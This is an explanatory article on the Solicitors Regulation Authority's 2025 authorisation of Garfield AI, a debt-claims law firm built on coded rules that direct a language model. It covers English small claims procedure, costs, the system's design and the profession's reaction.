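# The Solicitors Regulation Authority's authorisation of Garfield AI and the firm's first trial win

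## How law firms are regulated and how a small debt claim works

Garfield AI, formally Garfield.Law Ltd, is a law firm in England and Wales that pursues unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and delivers its services through an AI system. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorises and disciplines solicitors and their firms there, authorised it in spring 2025 and announced the decision on 6 May. It was the first firm of its kind to be authorised. On 14 May 2026, one of its clients won a contested trial using papers the system had prepared. The result was reported on 22 June.

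To judge the significance of the authorisation or the trial win, readers need to know who the law allows to do legal work for other people and how the county court handles small debt claims.

### Who may do legal work

It is easy to assume that only lawyers may do legal work. In England and Wales that is mostly wrong. In the *Legal Services Act 2007* Parliament reserved six activities to people and firms with permission: speaking for someone in court (a "right of audience"), the conduct of litigation, preparing certain property and court documents, preparing probate papers, the work of notaries, and administering oaths. The Act also has a much wider term, "legal activity", which takes in legal advice and help with disputes of any kind, but the government's explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007* make clear that the wider category is not regulated as a whole. So a person with no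 qualification at all can advise on a contract, write a demand for payment, negotiate a settlement or draw up a will. (A few fields have their own restrictions. Immigration advice is one.)

The reserved activity that matters for debt recovery is the conduct of litigation. Schedule 2 to the *Legal Services Act 2007* defines it in three parts: issuing proceedings before any court in England and Wales; commencing, prosecuting and defending those proceedings; and performing "ancillary functions". The only example it gives of an ancillary function is entering an appearance, the formal step by which a defendant joins the case. The third part is vague, and courts ruled in 2025 and 2026 on who may carry out litigation tasks inside a law firm.

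The Law Society's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a guide for litigators from the solicitors' professional body, confirms that no statute stops unauthorised staff from doing pre-litigation work. An unregulated software company with no lawyers could therefore lawfully sell demand letters, but it could not issue the claim for its customer. It would have to hand the case back to the customer, who could issue the claim personally. The Institute of Paralegals' *Guidelines & Ethics* explains that litigants in person (people who take part in a case without a lawyer acting for them) always have the right to conduct litigation in their own name. Even helping with the court papers carries some risk for the company, since the reserved work on documents extends to preparing an "instrument relating to court proceedings".

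Under the Act, only an authorised or exempt person may carry on a reserved activity. For litigation, the Law Society lists solicitors with a practising certificate, barristers, chartered legal executives, costs lawyers, and patent and trade mark attorneys, each with the relevant practising rights. The Court of Appeal noted in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* that firms need authorisation as well as the individuals in them.

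Carrying on a reserved activity without being entitled to is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. People have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing the offence. If the activity was litigation, the offender is also in contempt of court. An authorised firm commits an offence if an employee unlawfully does reserved work on its behalf, unless the firm took all reasonable precautions. Pretending to be entitled to carry on a reserved activity is a separate offence.

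These provisions concern a "person", which in law includes a company. A computer program is not a person and cannot hold an authorisation, so an authorised person has to be responsible for what it produces.

### What the SRA requires of a firm

The SRA is one of several legal regulators overseen by the Legal Services Board. The Act gives the Board nine objectives, including protecting consumers, improving access to justice, promoting competition and supporting the rule of law. These objectives can conflict. For example, a regulator that rejects an untried service protects potential customers from its risks but leaves them with their existing options, and someone with a small debt claim may not have any.

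Under the SRA's Authorisation of Firms Rules, a firm qualifies as a "recognised body" if all its managers and owners are legally qualified, and a solicitor practising alone can apply as a "recognised sole practice". A firm with non-lawyers among its owners or managers needs a licence as an alternative business structure, which the SRA grants in a different capacity, as LexisNexis' *Authorisation & approval* sets out. A company must also be registered in the UK and have at least one practising address there, or in England or Wales if it is a licensed body. The SRA approves the managers and owners as well as the firm.

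Every firm must then have two SRA-approved compliance officers, one responsible for legal practice (the COLP) and the other for finance and administration (the COFA). Under the SRA's rule 8, each must be a manager or employee who consents to the role and is not disqualified from it. The COLP must be an authorised lawyer, but Solicitor News notes that the COFA can be a finance director or practice manager with no legal qualification. After a series of scandals at law firms, the SRA proposed barring anyone who can make significant management decisions alone from holding either post. Today's Conveyancer reported that the Legal Services Board had approved the plan.

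Once authorised, a firm must follow the SRA's code of conduct for firms, and its solicitors must follow a separate code for individuals. Both codes rest on principles that Parliament wrote into the Act: independence and integrity, proper standards of work, the client's best interests, confidentiality, and a duty to the court that applies to anyone who litigates or appears there. The duty to the court can conflict with the other principles. A solicitor may not mislead a judge to help a client, and this applies whether a person or software drafted the document.

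Firms must also carry professional indemnity insurance on minimum terms, so that clients who lose money through a firm's negligence can be compensated. The SRA's previous handbook already made authorisation depend on compliance with the insurance and compensation fund rules, and it let the SRA refuse a firm whose managers and owners it found unsuitable as a group.

Finally, the SRA can attach conditions to a firm's authorisation. A condition is a formal restriction on that firm alone, such as a bar on some type of work or a requirement to take a specified step. The other rules described here apply to solicitors' firms generally, whatever software they use.

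### A small claim from first letter to bailiff

Most money claims of up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, a simplified procedure in the county court. Claims for personal injury and housing repairs have lower limits. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, a chapter of the Civil Procedure Rules, governs the track and excludes formal disclosure of documents and most of the rules on evidence.

The creditor first sends the debtor a **letter before action**, which sets out the debt and demands payment. Courts expect the parties to follow a practice direction on conduct before a claim, and Which?'s *How to use the small claims court* tells readers to complete the direction's steps before starting one. Legal Choices' *Check if you can make a small claim* understates the letter's importance by presenting it as simply a good idea.

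If the debtor doesn't pay after the letter, the creditor becomes the claimant and issues a claim, either online or on a paper form called N1. The particulars of claim state the facts and the sum due. According to the government's guide, *Make a court claim for money*, claimants can add interest, usually at 8% a year, though separate rules cover late payment between businesses. On £2,000, 8% is £160 a year, or about 44p a day. The claimant pays an issue fee when making the claim.

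**Default judgment or defence.** The court sends the claim to the defendant with a date for a response. If the defendant does not respond by then, the claimant can ask for judgment without a hearing, which is called default judgment. A defendant who disputes the debt files a defence instead, and may also counterclaim, which means bringing a claim of their own in the same case. For example, a customer who has not paid a builder might say the work was bad and cost money to put right. The defendant pays a fee based on the counterclaim's value, and the claimant then has a claim to defend. Citizens Advice's *Making a small claim* advises claimants in this position to check the facts behind the counterclaim and look for evidence against them.

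Each side then fills in a directions questionnaire, a form on how the case should proceed. The small claims version, *N180 Directions questionnaire (Small Claims Track)* (2024), covers mediation. A party who thinks the judge needs to hear the case in person gives reasons on the form, such as a factual dispute that depends on witnesses.

**Mediation** is now compulsory for disputed claims of £10,000 or less. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE small claims track automatic referral to mediation pilot scheme* sets out the scheme, which runs until 6 April 2027. Mediation is free and takes up to an hour. A court mediator telephones the two sides separately and tries to find terms they both accept. Any agreement is binding. A party who does not attend, or makes no effort, risks having the case struck out (dismissed without a trial) or paying costs even after winning.

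**Directions, witness statements and the bundle.** If mediation fails, the court fixes a hearing, with at least 21 days' notice, and tells the parties what to prepare. Under the standard direction, each side has until 14 days before the hearing to send the court and its opponent every document it relies on. The assembled documents are called the bundle. For a dispute over goods or building work, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* suggests the contract, estimates, invoices, photographs and a list of any defects. The judge decides whether to order written witness statements, based on factors that include the sum at stake and whether the parties have lawyers. If a party ignores such an order, the judge may disregard the evidence.

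The claimant must also pay a hearing fee by the court's deadline. Missing it ends the claim at once, with no further order.

A district judge usually hears a small claim, often in the judge's own room. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, and witnesses need not take an oath. The judge can question witnesses before anyone else does and can limit cross-examination by time or subject. Parties may present their own case or use a lawyer, and a company may send an officer or employee. A lay representative (anyone who is not a lawyer) may also speak for a party, but normally only if that party attends. The judge generally gives a decision and brief reasons the same day.

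Under Part 27, a party can ask the judge to decide the claim without it attending the hearing, provided it gives at least seven days' notice and has served its documents. A claimant who stays away without notice may lose the claim. If all parties agree, the judge can decide the claim on the documents alone, without a hearing. Local Government Lawyer's *CPR Committee consults on allowing judges to decide small claims without a hearing* describes a proposal to let judges do this without the parties' consent, following a pilot at five court centres that ended in October 2025. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *CPRC Consultation* (2026) took responses until 31 July 2026. If the change is made, judges will decide more small claims on the documents alone.

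**Enforcement.** Some debtors ignore a judgment ordering them to pay. The court enforces the judgment only if the claimant asks and pays another fee. The claimant can ask the court to question the debtor about their means, send bailiffs, take instalments from wages, freeze a bank account or put a charge on property. A county court bailiff's warrant covers sums up to £5,000, and High Court enforcement is available from £600. These methods don't help much if the debtor has no money.

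The fees for starting and hearing a claim, from the official list *Civil court fees (EX50)*, rise in bands:

| Sum claimed, including interest | Issue fee | Hearing fee |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to £300 | £35 | £27 |
| £300.01 to £500 | £50 | £59 |
| £500.01 to £1,000 | £70 | £85 |
| £1,000.01 to £1,500 | £80 | £123 |
| £1,500.01 to £3,000 | £115 | £181 |
| £3,000.01 to £5,000 | £205 | £346 |
| £5,000.01 to £10,000 | £455 | £346 |

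Many court fees rose on 13 July 2026, but New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2026) noted that the order did not change these two sets. Enforcement fees did rise. The government's *Court and tribunal fees* lists £96 for a bailiff's warrant, £69 for an order to question the debtor, and £139 each for an order against wages, a bank account or property.

### Why creditors write off a £2,000 invoice

The loser in most English litigation pays a good part of the winner's legal bill, but on the small claims track the loser usually pays almost none of it. Rule 27.14 in Part 27 forbids the court to award costs, apart from a short list of exceptions. The winner gets back court fees, reasonable travel expenses, up to £95 a day for earnings lost by attending, and up to £750 for an expert. There is also a fixed sum for the lawyer's work in issuing the claim, which the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction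 45 sets at £80 for a debt between £1,000 and £5,000 when the court serves the papers. A judge can award more against a party who has behaved unreasonably, but Advicenow's *Legal costs and who pays them* says this happens only "very occasionally", and turning down a settlement offer is not enough by itself.

The rule is meant to let ordinary people sue a company, or defend a claim, without fear of a ruinous bill for the other side's solicitors. But it also means that creditors who hire a solicitor must pay the solicitor's fees themselves, even if they win.

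Judges assessing costs start from the official *Solicitors' guideline hourly rates*. Outside London, the 2026 rates run from £200 for a newer solicitor to £295 for one with more than eight years' experience, with trainees and paralegals at £142. Firms can set their own rates. If a debtor defends a claim for an unpaid £2,000 invoice, a newer solicitor might spend five hours on the case, which is not much for a letter, a claim, a mediation, a bundle and a hearing. At £200 an hour, the bill is £1,000 before VAT, and court fees add £296.

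If the creditor wins and the debtor pays, the creditor recovers the £296 along with the £80. The creditor has then spent £1,000 to collect £2,080 and keeps £1,080, a little over half the debt. With the most senior solicitor, the figure falls to £605. If the creditor loses, or wins against someone who cannot pay, the creditor loses the full £1,296 as well as the original debt. On these numbers, the claim is worth bringing only if the chance of winning *and* collecting is better than about 55%. With a £900 invoice, the same five hours would leave the creditor with a loss even after winning and collecting in full.

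The creditor would do far better if the claim were undefended. Two hours of the same solicitor's time would cost £400, the creditor would recover £102 in fixed costs with a default judgment, and about £1,700 of the debt would be left. But the creditor does not know at the outset whether the debtor will defend the claim, and a debtor who understands the costs rule has a reason to file a defence and wait.

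The creditor can instead claim without a lawyer, as the track's designers intended. This saves the £1,000, but the creditor has to spend hours doing the work and learning a procedure they may use only once. The only payment for their time is the allowance for attending the hearing. For a sole trader with customers to serve, it can be sensible to write off the debt.

The solicitor in the example spends most of their hours reading and drafting, and software might reduce that part of the bill. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text by predicting likely continuations. A hallucination is plausible but false output from such a model, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case.

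## Building the system, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Philip Young retired from Cooke, Young & Keidan, the City of London litigation firm he had co-founded, and spent three months driving across the United States. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the trip, and Young, who had learned to program on 1980s home computers, started experimenting with it. GPT-4, a much more capable model, followed in spring 2023. In The Geek in Review's podcast interview *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), he recalled that by then he had time on his hands and wanted a project that was "nerdy as well as legal".

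Young's idea for the project came from the experience of his brother-in-law, Andy King, a self-employed plumber near Sheffield. Some of King's customers didn't pay, and Young had been helping him pursue them through the county court for sums of £2,000 or £3,000. King told Legal Futures, for *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, that he usually had to write such debts off, and that many people know this and "use it to get free labour and goods".

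Young thought these claims would suit software because they tend to depend on facts and procedure and rarely raise difficult legal questions. His co-founder, Daniel Long, calls them a series of "closed problem spaces", meaning that each step has a limited range of inputs and outcomes.

Long, whom the press usually describes as a quantum physicist, had studied physics, worked at biotech and fintech start-ups, and done some quantum research. When he met Young, he was turning to a PhD in neuromorphic photonics, which uses light and superconducting circuits to build computers modelled on the brain. He gave up the PhD for the company. In *Daniel Long*, an episode of the firm's podcast Litigating AI, he remembers sitting in a coffee shop and staring at Young's flowchart of all the paths a small debt claim can take. He first coded the chart as one giant block of if-then-else statements, which soon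 became unmanageable. He replaced it with a separate module for each stage of a claim, defining the actions available at that point. Programmers can add a stage, or eventually another type of claim, without rewriting the rest.

The two also applied for a government grant. According to Young, one of the three assessors called the idea revolutionary and another saw nothing novel in it. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) gave the second assessor some support, noting that DoNotPay, a consumer app, was already offering cheap help with small claims through online forms in 2018, and that many law firms already used AI in their work. On that view, the main difference with Garfield was that a regulated solicitor took responsibility for what the software produced.

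### Coded rules in charge of a language model

According to the founders, Garfield AI's system has two parts, and the part that uses technology older than LLMs controls the system. Law360, a legal news service, instead described the firm as powered entirely by an LLM.

The controlling part is a deterministic expert system, which follows coded rules and gives the same output for the same input. Long jokes that it is a distillation of Young's brain. The coded rules model the Civil Procedure Rules and determine which steps the client can take at each point, how long the client must wait before the next one, and which documents the court requires. They also cover some substantive law, such as the time limit for suing.

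The other part, the LLM, handles material that is hard to process with fixed rules, such as a PDF invoice in an unfamiliar layout or a client's rambling account of a dispute. Young told the Law Gazette only that the model was "enterprise grade".

In another podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Long explained how the parts fit together. When a client uploads a document or types a message, several LLMs run in parallel, each working out how one part of the claim should change. The system turns their output into structured data, such as a date, a sum of money or a company number, instead of sending it straight back to the client. Ordinary code then tests the data against the rules, so no LLM has to judge whether the claim looks valid. If the limit is £10,000, for example, the code compares the amount claimed with that figure.

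The system then shows the client what it has extracted. In Long's example, the system identifies a company number on an invoice as the client's own and shows this to the client, who can correct it. Once the client has approved and paid for a document and Young has checked it, the expert system sends it out.

Long divides the work this way because some tasks have to be done right every time, and an LLM is unlikely to manage that. Young asked him whether better models might take over more of the rules. Long answered "Maybe", but saw little benefit. The firm would avoid writing a rule down once, but would then pay for a model to apply it less efficiently in every case. This argument would still hold if LLMs improved on those of 2023, provided somebody had written the right rules.

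People with a small claim could also ask a general chatbot, but they would have to know what to ask, notice when a deadline was approaching, and recognise a wrong answer. Lord Justice Birss, then deputy head of civil justice, addressed the last problem in a June 2025 speech to expert witnesses, reported by the barrister Matthew Lee in *Seven key insights* (2025). Drawing on the official guidance for judges, Birss called AI "a poor and unsafe tool for finding the answer to a question" when the person asking can't tell whether the answer is correct. Most people suing over their first unpaid invoice are in that position. Young, who sells an alternative, has called the use of consumer chatbots by unrepresented people "unsatisfactory and dangerous".

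General tools have nevertheless become decent at drafting. The senior judge Lord Briggs said in 2026 that they could turn a layperson's stream of consciousness into "passable Particulars of Claim", according to *AI and the civil justice system*, a note on his speech by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person easier to digest, as Legal Cheek reported in *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026), although judges also have to look out for fake cases. The case for the hybrid design therefore now depends more on its checks on the drafting, and on having a solicitor who is accountable for the result, than on better prose.

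Those checks work well against mistakes that a lawyer can foresee and write a rule for. Code can reject a claim for £10,400, refuse to request default judgment before the defendant's time to respond has expired, or insert the text of a statute from a stored copy. The stored copy matters because AI can misquote statutes. TheLawyerMag's *An AI law firm just won its first court case* reports that a London court publicly reprimanded Pinsent Masons, a large conventional firm, over AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation. The system avoids inventing precedents by not proposing case law at all.

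The checks are much weaker against bad inputs. Suppose an invoice fell due on 1 March 2019 and the creditor signs up in the summer of 2025, after the usual six-year limit has passed. If the LLM misreads the year as 2020, the code will correctly apply the six-year rule to the wrong date and let the claim through. Somebody has to compare the extracted date with the invoice, and a client who clicks "approve" without looking won't catch the error. Rules about deadlines also won't reveal facts the client leaves out, such as a customer's complaint about a leak the day after a plumber's visit.

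Rules can also be incomplete. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, raised this about LawFairy, a later firm built on coded immigration rules. In Thomas (2026), *Future of law*, he warned that such a system may fail to recognise that a set of facts engages an exception its rules do not capture. Debt claims have exceptions too. A part payment can restart the six-year period, for instance, so a check that ignored part payments would turn away good claims. And an error in a coded rule recurs in every case it touches, whereas a tired solicitor's slip usually affects one client. (It is also easier to find and fix.)

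The founders dealt with these problems mainly by testing. Long says the team spent 30–40% of its time building the product and most of the rest testing it. Besides running ordinary software tests, the team had an LLM play users with a small debt or a different kind of problem, and ran many of these conversations in parallel to see whether the system classified them correctly. Testing a process with so many branches this way takes little effort, but it is less good at finding surprises because the simulated users only do what the model generates. Young told Legal Futures that the firm could track the quality of the results mathematically, but he gave no error rate.

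### One invoice from upload to trial bundle

A builder with an unpaid invoice for £2,000, for example, first goes through the identity and money-laundering checks that any law firm must carry out, then uploads the invoice and any contract or correspondence. Clients who use Xero, a bookkeeping service, can have the system import overdue invoices and contact details from it. According to Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the firm's app store listing, they can also create claims in bulk. The system extracts the parties, dates, amounts and line items, and asks about anything missing, such as what the two sides agreed verbally.

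The code then checks whether this is a small debt claim. The sum must be within £10,000, and the claim must be in time. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young gives the time limit as six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for one made as a deed. An arbitration clause in the contract rules the claim out, because the parties have agreed to settle disputes elsewhere. If the claim passes, the system works out what interest the builder can claim under the contract or statute.

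If the debtor is a company, the system next looks up its status and latest accounts at Companies House, the public register, and uses them to give a view on whether it is solvent. This takes the builder no effort and could save a pointless court fee. But accounts can be many months old, and private individuals don't file any, so the check will often be no use to a plumber like King, whose debtors may well be householders.

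The builder now chooses between a "polite chaser", which costs £2 and asks for payment, and a formal letter before action, which costs £7.50. The system drafts the letter and the builder checks the facts. The system can then email or post it, or the builder can download and send it. Legal Futures reported that the letters make clear to the debtor that Garfield is an AI system.

If the debtor replies that the work was poor, the system reads the reply, prompts the builder for the information it needs to assess the complaint, and drafts a response. The builder has to supply the photographs, the messages and an honest account of the job. The builder also decides whether to settle for £1,500.

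If no acceptable offer comes, the system drafts the claim form and particulars of claim, adds interest, and files them electronically once the builder approves. Young says the small claims system is almost unique among English courts in having an API, which lets outside software exchange data directly with the court.

What happens next depends on the debtor:

- If the debtor pays, the case is over.
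- If the debtor ignores the claim, the system applies for default judgment and then prepares a letter telling the debtor about the judgment and asking for the money.
- If the debtor admits owing all or part of the sum, perhaps asking for time to pay, the system takes the builder through whether to accept.
- If the debtor files a defence, the system helps the builder answer it, along with any counterclaim, and prepare for the compulsory mediation call.

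Young estimates that debtors defend about 2 to 5% of claims. The client has to do the most work on these claims. The builder has to explain what happened, find the documents that prove it and speak to the mediator. If mediation fails, the system assembles the bundle as a PDF and drafts a skeleton argument, a short written outline of the builder's case. It also produces a note for people who have never been to court, covering things like wearing a suit, arriving on time and addressing the judge.

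The system's work stops before the hearing, where the builder must speak or pay a lawyer to do it. Young has said he is not enthusiastic about AI advocacy except in tiny claims. In 2025 he was planning to offer clients a junior barrister for the hearing and to add a module for enforcing judgments. The firm's list of steps, which Artificial Lawyer reproduced, ends with "get your money back", but the product could not yet help a creditor enforce a judgment against someone who wouldn't pay.

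Solicitors can use the same system for their own clients. They upload the documents, put their own letterhead on the letters and send them out themselves. The system sends only the court papers directly.

### What the steps cost

Clients pay for each document, and the firm charges no subscription and takes no share of the money recovered. The firm's 2026 listing on Xero still gave the launch prices of £2 and £7.50, excluding VAT. Reports differ on the price of the court claim. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* priced the claim form and particulars at £50 together. Legal Futures reported that once a claim is under way the firm charges the fixed costs that the rules let a winner recover, which would be £80 for the builder's £2,000 claim. Adding the two letters brings the total to £59.50 or £89.50 before VAT, plus the court fee and anything the firm charges for requesting judgment. The solicitor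 in the earlier example charged £400 for an undefended claim.

The Xero listing also describes the service as about ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm. That is true of the letter before action when compared with at least one competitor. *Debt recovery* (2026), a conventional firm's price list, lists a letter of claim at £75 plus VAT. The same firm charges £250 plus VAT to issue an undisputed claim of up to £5,000, so Garfield is three to five times cheaper at that step. Conventional firms with fixed fees had already made the easy cases affordable for some creditors. However, the fixed prices in *Debt recovery* stop applying when the debtor disputes the debt, and the creditor may then be paying by the hour.

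A defended claim costs more with Garfield too. In *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊 interviewed Tamires Camal Taquidir, a hospitality consultant who used the system to claim £5,000 in unpaid fees. She had paid the firm about £400 by the time the court fixed a trial date. Individual documents cost from £7 to just under £100. Court fees added about £800. The magazine put the cost of a conventional lawyer at £1,500 to £3,000.

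Young says the firm sets each fee, wherever possible, at or below what the court allows a winner to recover, so that successful clients should get most of their money back. That is plausible for a claim that ends in default judgment, but less so for a defended one, because a winner recovers so little on the small claims track. A client who goes to trial will probably have to pay most of a £400 bill even if they win.

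### The judges' early reception

Once he had an advanced prototype, Young showed it to senior judges before he approached the SRA, because he thought he would be wasting his time if they hated the concept. Judges cannot endorse a private product, but by his account they favoured the idea.

Garfield had a more public showing on 29 November 2024, at the national forum of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. The Law Gazette reported that the audience included senior judges. According to Law360, Birss told the Council that month that Garfield was "absolutely at the core of what we can do for access to justice". Legal Futures reported the same words, but with Birss applying them to AI technology "as demonstrated by Garfield". In that version, he was praising a type of technology and using the firm as an example, which fits better with the rule against endorsing products.

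The official record does not show which is right. The Civil Justice Council published speeches by four people at the forum, none of them Birss. Its programme, the *13th National Forum* (2024), lists sessions on data, enforcement and digital disadvantage but none on AI. The evidence for the remark therefore comes from the press reports.

Whichever version is correct, Birss was reacting to a demonstration. The firm was not authorised in November 2024 and could not yet lawfully issue a claim for anyone.

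## The regulator's eight-month review and its decision in spring 2025

Young had a sideline in professional discipline and negligence cases during his City career, so he knew the rules for solicitors well. Early in the project he concluded that filing claims for users counted as conducting litigation, and that he would need the SRA's permission to run the system. He took the prototype to the SRA after the judges reacted well to it.

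### Eight months of questions

Young gave The Geek in Review the fullest account of the review. The SRA first had to decide whether it could regulate the firm, which depended on whether the system's work was a reserved legal activity. Young complained that Parliament had "never troubled itself to define" the conduct of litigation. That is a little unfair, since the 2007 Act's definition begins with issuing proceedings, which the system does. But someone could have argued that the clients were issuing their own claims and using the system only as a sophisticated form. If the SRA had accepted that, the founders might have been free to trade without a regulator. Young thought the case law was clear enough, and the SRA agreed that the firm would be conducting litigation.

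Before deciding whether to authorise the firm, the SRA spent eight months asking whether the founders were fit and proper people to run a law firm, how the product worked, how it would improve access to justice, and whether a firm of this type could follow the existing rules. It also asked whether the software affected a solicitor's duties to the court. Young says this became a long discussion about who would be responsible for the system's work, and he answered that he would.

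He described the process to Legal Futures as "very exhaustive" and told the Law Gazette that the SRA had put him through "a grilling". He meant both as praise, though a successful applicant has an obvious reason to say the process was hard. The SRA's account is shorter but broadly consistent with his. The SRA said in its news release that it had considered the firm's processes with the owners to assure itself that an AI service could meet its rules. It asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. A conflict could easily arise if, for example, a builder used the system to sue a company that was also using it to pursue someone else. The SRA also checked how the firm was managing the risk of hallucinations.

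The SRA did not mention testing the software or requiring a specific level of accuracy. Its approval is therefore decent evidence that the firm had sensible procedures, but much weaker evidence about how often the system makes mistakes.

If the eight-month review ended with the authorisation, it began around July 2024, and the demonstration to the Civil Justice Council came about halfway through. The applicant was a very small company, with net assets of about £85,000 at the end of May 2024, according to Endole's *Garfield.Law Limited*, a profile based on company filings. Compensation for nine lost claims of £10,000 would have exceeded that amount, so clients depended heavily on the firm's compulsory insurance.

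### The date of the authorisation

The SRA granted the firm's licence on 14 March 2025, with effect from the same day, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, although published dates for the authorisation range from March to June. The SRA's *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) to its board of 29 April also dates the authorisation to March. The public announcement followed on Tuesday 6 May.

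The Guardian and one of the hosts of The Geek in Review gave the date as April, which matches neither event. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) gives June in the line under its headline and May in the article itself. The announcement was in May, so June appears to be a mistake.

The firm had therefore been authorised for more than seven weeks before the announcement, and it took on its first users in March. In Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, Young said he had agreed a "six-month stealth roll-out" with the SRA, which would have lasted until mid-September. He said the firm had to launch publicly because journalists noticed it. He had not expected the Financial Times to run the story, and he spent the next week and a half dealing with a large number of messages.

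The SRA gave its board a different impression. Its July *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) credited the regulator's "proactive media work" with 58 pieces of coverage, including articles in the Financial Times and The Times. The Law Gazette also believed that the SRA had given the Financial Times the story over the bank holiday weekend, when business news is scarce. Both versions could be true if a journalist found the firm first and the SRA then decided to publicise it. The SRA had its description of the firm ready by 29 April, because parts of that month's board report reappear almost word for word in the news release.

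The publicity cut a six-month trial period to less than two months. Young had to handle the rush of interest while personally checking every document the system produced.

### A licence for a company

The SRA licensed Garfield.Law Limited as an alternative business structure, a type of firm that can have non-lawyer owners. The firm has angel investors, and Endole lists nine shareholders.

The firm's entry on the SRA register does not mention AI or software. It allows the firm to carry on five of the six reserved legal activities, all except notarial work. The five include probate and speaking in court, neither of which the system does. The entry's terms are all general, and none limits the firm to debts of up to £10,000. As far as the register shows, the licence would allow much more than small debt claims, and the firm does only those because that is what its founders built.

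The SRA did not license the software itself, so the firm can replace its language model without applying for a new licence, though the new version would still have to meet the SRA's rules. An unregulated company that bought a copy of the system would not gain the right to issue claims for its customers. A conventional law firm that uses the system for its own clients relies on its own authorisation.

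The SRA said that "named regulated solicitors" would be responsible for everything the system produced and for anything that went wrong. At Garfield this mostly means Young. The register lists him as head of legal practice and as head of finance and administration, so he holds both compliance posts, and company filings list him as director, secretary and controller. The SRA knows whom to pursue if the system harms a client, but the firm has no separate compliance officer who could challenge him. The SRA plans to keep people who can take major decisions alone out of these posts, so Garfield might have to change this arrangement if the plan applies to firms this small.

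### The "AI-only" label and the staff

The SRA called Garfield its first "purely AI-based" firm, and Legal Futures used "AI-only" in its headline, but press reports also described human staff. Legal Futures reported a team of around 15, including four solicitors and a barrister, while the Law Gazette described a start-up with five employees.

The two staff figures are compatible. Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, an interview with Young, reports a core team of five and a wider team of 15. The wider team includes a barrister and three solicitors who work as consultants when needed. Young is the fourth solicitor.

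He told the same interviewer that Garfield was a regulated firm "not providing services through human lawyers". That is a fair description of the client's experience, since a client normally gets a letter without speaking to a lawyer. It is less accurate about how the letter is produced, because at launch Young read every document before it went out. He might call this supervision, like a partner checking a trainee's draft, but the client still benefits from a solicitor's review.

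The term "AI-only" is also misleading about the technology, because coded rules control the language model. Young said the mainstream media "don't get the nuances" of the hybrid design. The SRA's headline called the firm "AI-driven", which is more accurate than "purely AI-based", the term used in the opening paragraph.

The term "law firm" also needs qualifying. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* noted a statement on Garfield's website that it would not give legal advice on the merits of a case, but Legal Futures reported that the system does advise users whether they have a claim. The most likely explanation is that the system checks whether a claim is in time and of the right type, but gives no opinion on whether a judge will believe the client's version of events, which is what many people go to a solicitor for.

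### Why the SRA said yes

Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, called the approval "a landmark moment for legal services in this country". In the SRA's release, he argued mainly that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help, so the regulator could not "pull up the drawbridge" on new ideas that might do the public a lot of good. The SRA also said in the release that AI could make legal services better, quicker and cheaper.

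Philip weighed these benefits against the danger to clients and public trust. He said that every new firm brings some risk, but "the risks around an AI-driven law firm are novel". The SRA had therefore worked closely with the founders and would monitor the firm closely, partly because he expected more firms like it.

Legal IT Insider found the remark about novel risks slightly curious, and Philip did not say which risks he meant. Hallucination is the only risk in the release that is specific to AI, since poor work, leaked information and conflicts of interest can occur at any law firm. Law360 reported that the SRA had also warned of biases in AI that could lead to unfair outcomes.

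Garfield had not yet issued a claim when the SRA announced the decision, so its benefits were still predictions and nobody could say how much money it would recover for people like King. The SRA was also inclined to favour this sort of project, since supporting technology that improves access to legal services is one of its strategic priorities. According to its April board report, it had won government funding for its own 18-month project, which had produced a prototype generative AI tool to help people identify their legal problems.

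Still, if the SRA had refused, some creditors would have gone on writing off debts owed to them, and others would have drafted their claims with a general chatbot and had no solicitor to hold responsible. A cautious approval with a solicitor checking everything was probably safer for them than a refusal. That argument depends on the solicitor checking everything, but Young already planned to move to checking samples.

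### First reactions

The Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called the decision "a significant milestone" but said the profession must make sure the necessary safeguards were in place. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025), he also stressed that solicitors remain accountable to their clients "regardless of the technology used", which was already the SRA's position.

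Corsino San Miguel, a member of the Scottish Government legal directorate's AI research group, wrote about the decision in a personal capacity in the Law Society of Scotland's journal on 21 May. He argued that the SRA had authorised a firm "not on the strength of its associates but on the architecture" of an AI assistant. This overstates the software's role, given how much of the review concerned the people and their accountability. More accurately, he observed that at Garfield the software acts first and the human oversees it. He called the decision "regulation done right", but asked how new lawyers would be trained if systems took over their early tasks. Drafting routine letters and claims is one of the ways junior lawyers learn.

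Young had worried that his fellow lawyers would take him "behind the proverbial woodshed" when the news came out. He later told Legal Futures that the overwhelming majority of comments had been kind and positive, partly, he thought, because lawyers prefer AI designed by other lawyers. The comments that reached him may not represent the profession's views.

Some people expected trouble for conventional firms. In *What the first AI law firm tells other practices about compliance*, the compliance trainer Karen Garthwaite warned them to expect more detailed questions from the SRA about any AI they used, and to make sure their insurance covered it. Viv Williams, a law firm consultant, was more worried about competition. In Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025), Williams said that a firm with a debt recovery department was "competing now against a computer,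 effectively", and doubted that owners in their 60s and 70s would adapt. Young replied that he had built the system for law firms too, so that they could handle more claims without hiring many more staff. This may reassure small firm owners who are willing to use it, but it is less reassuring for people looking for jobs.

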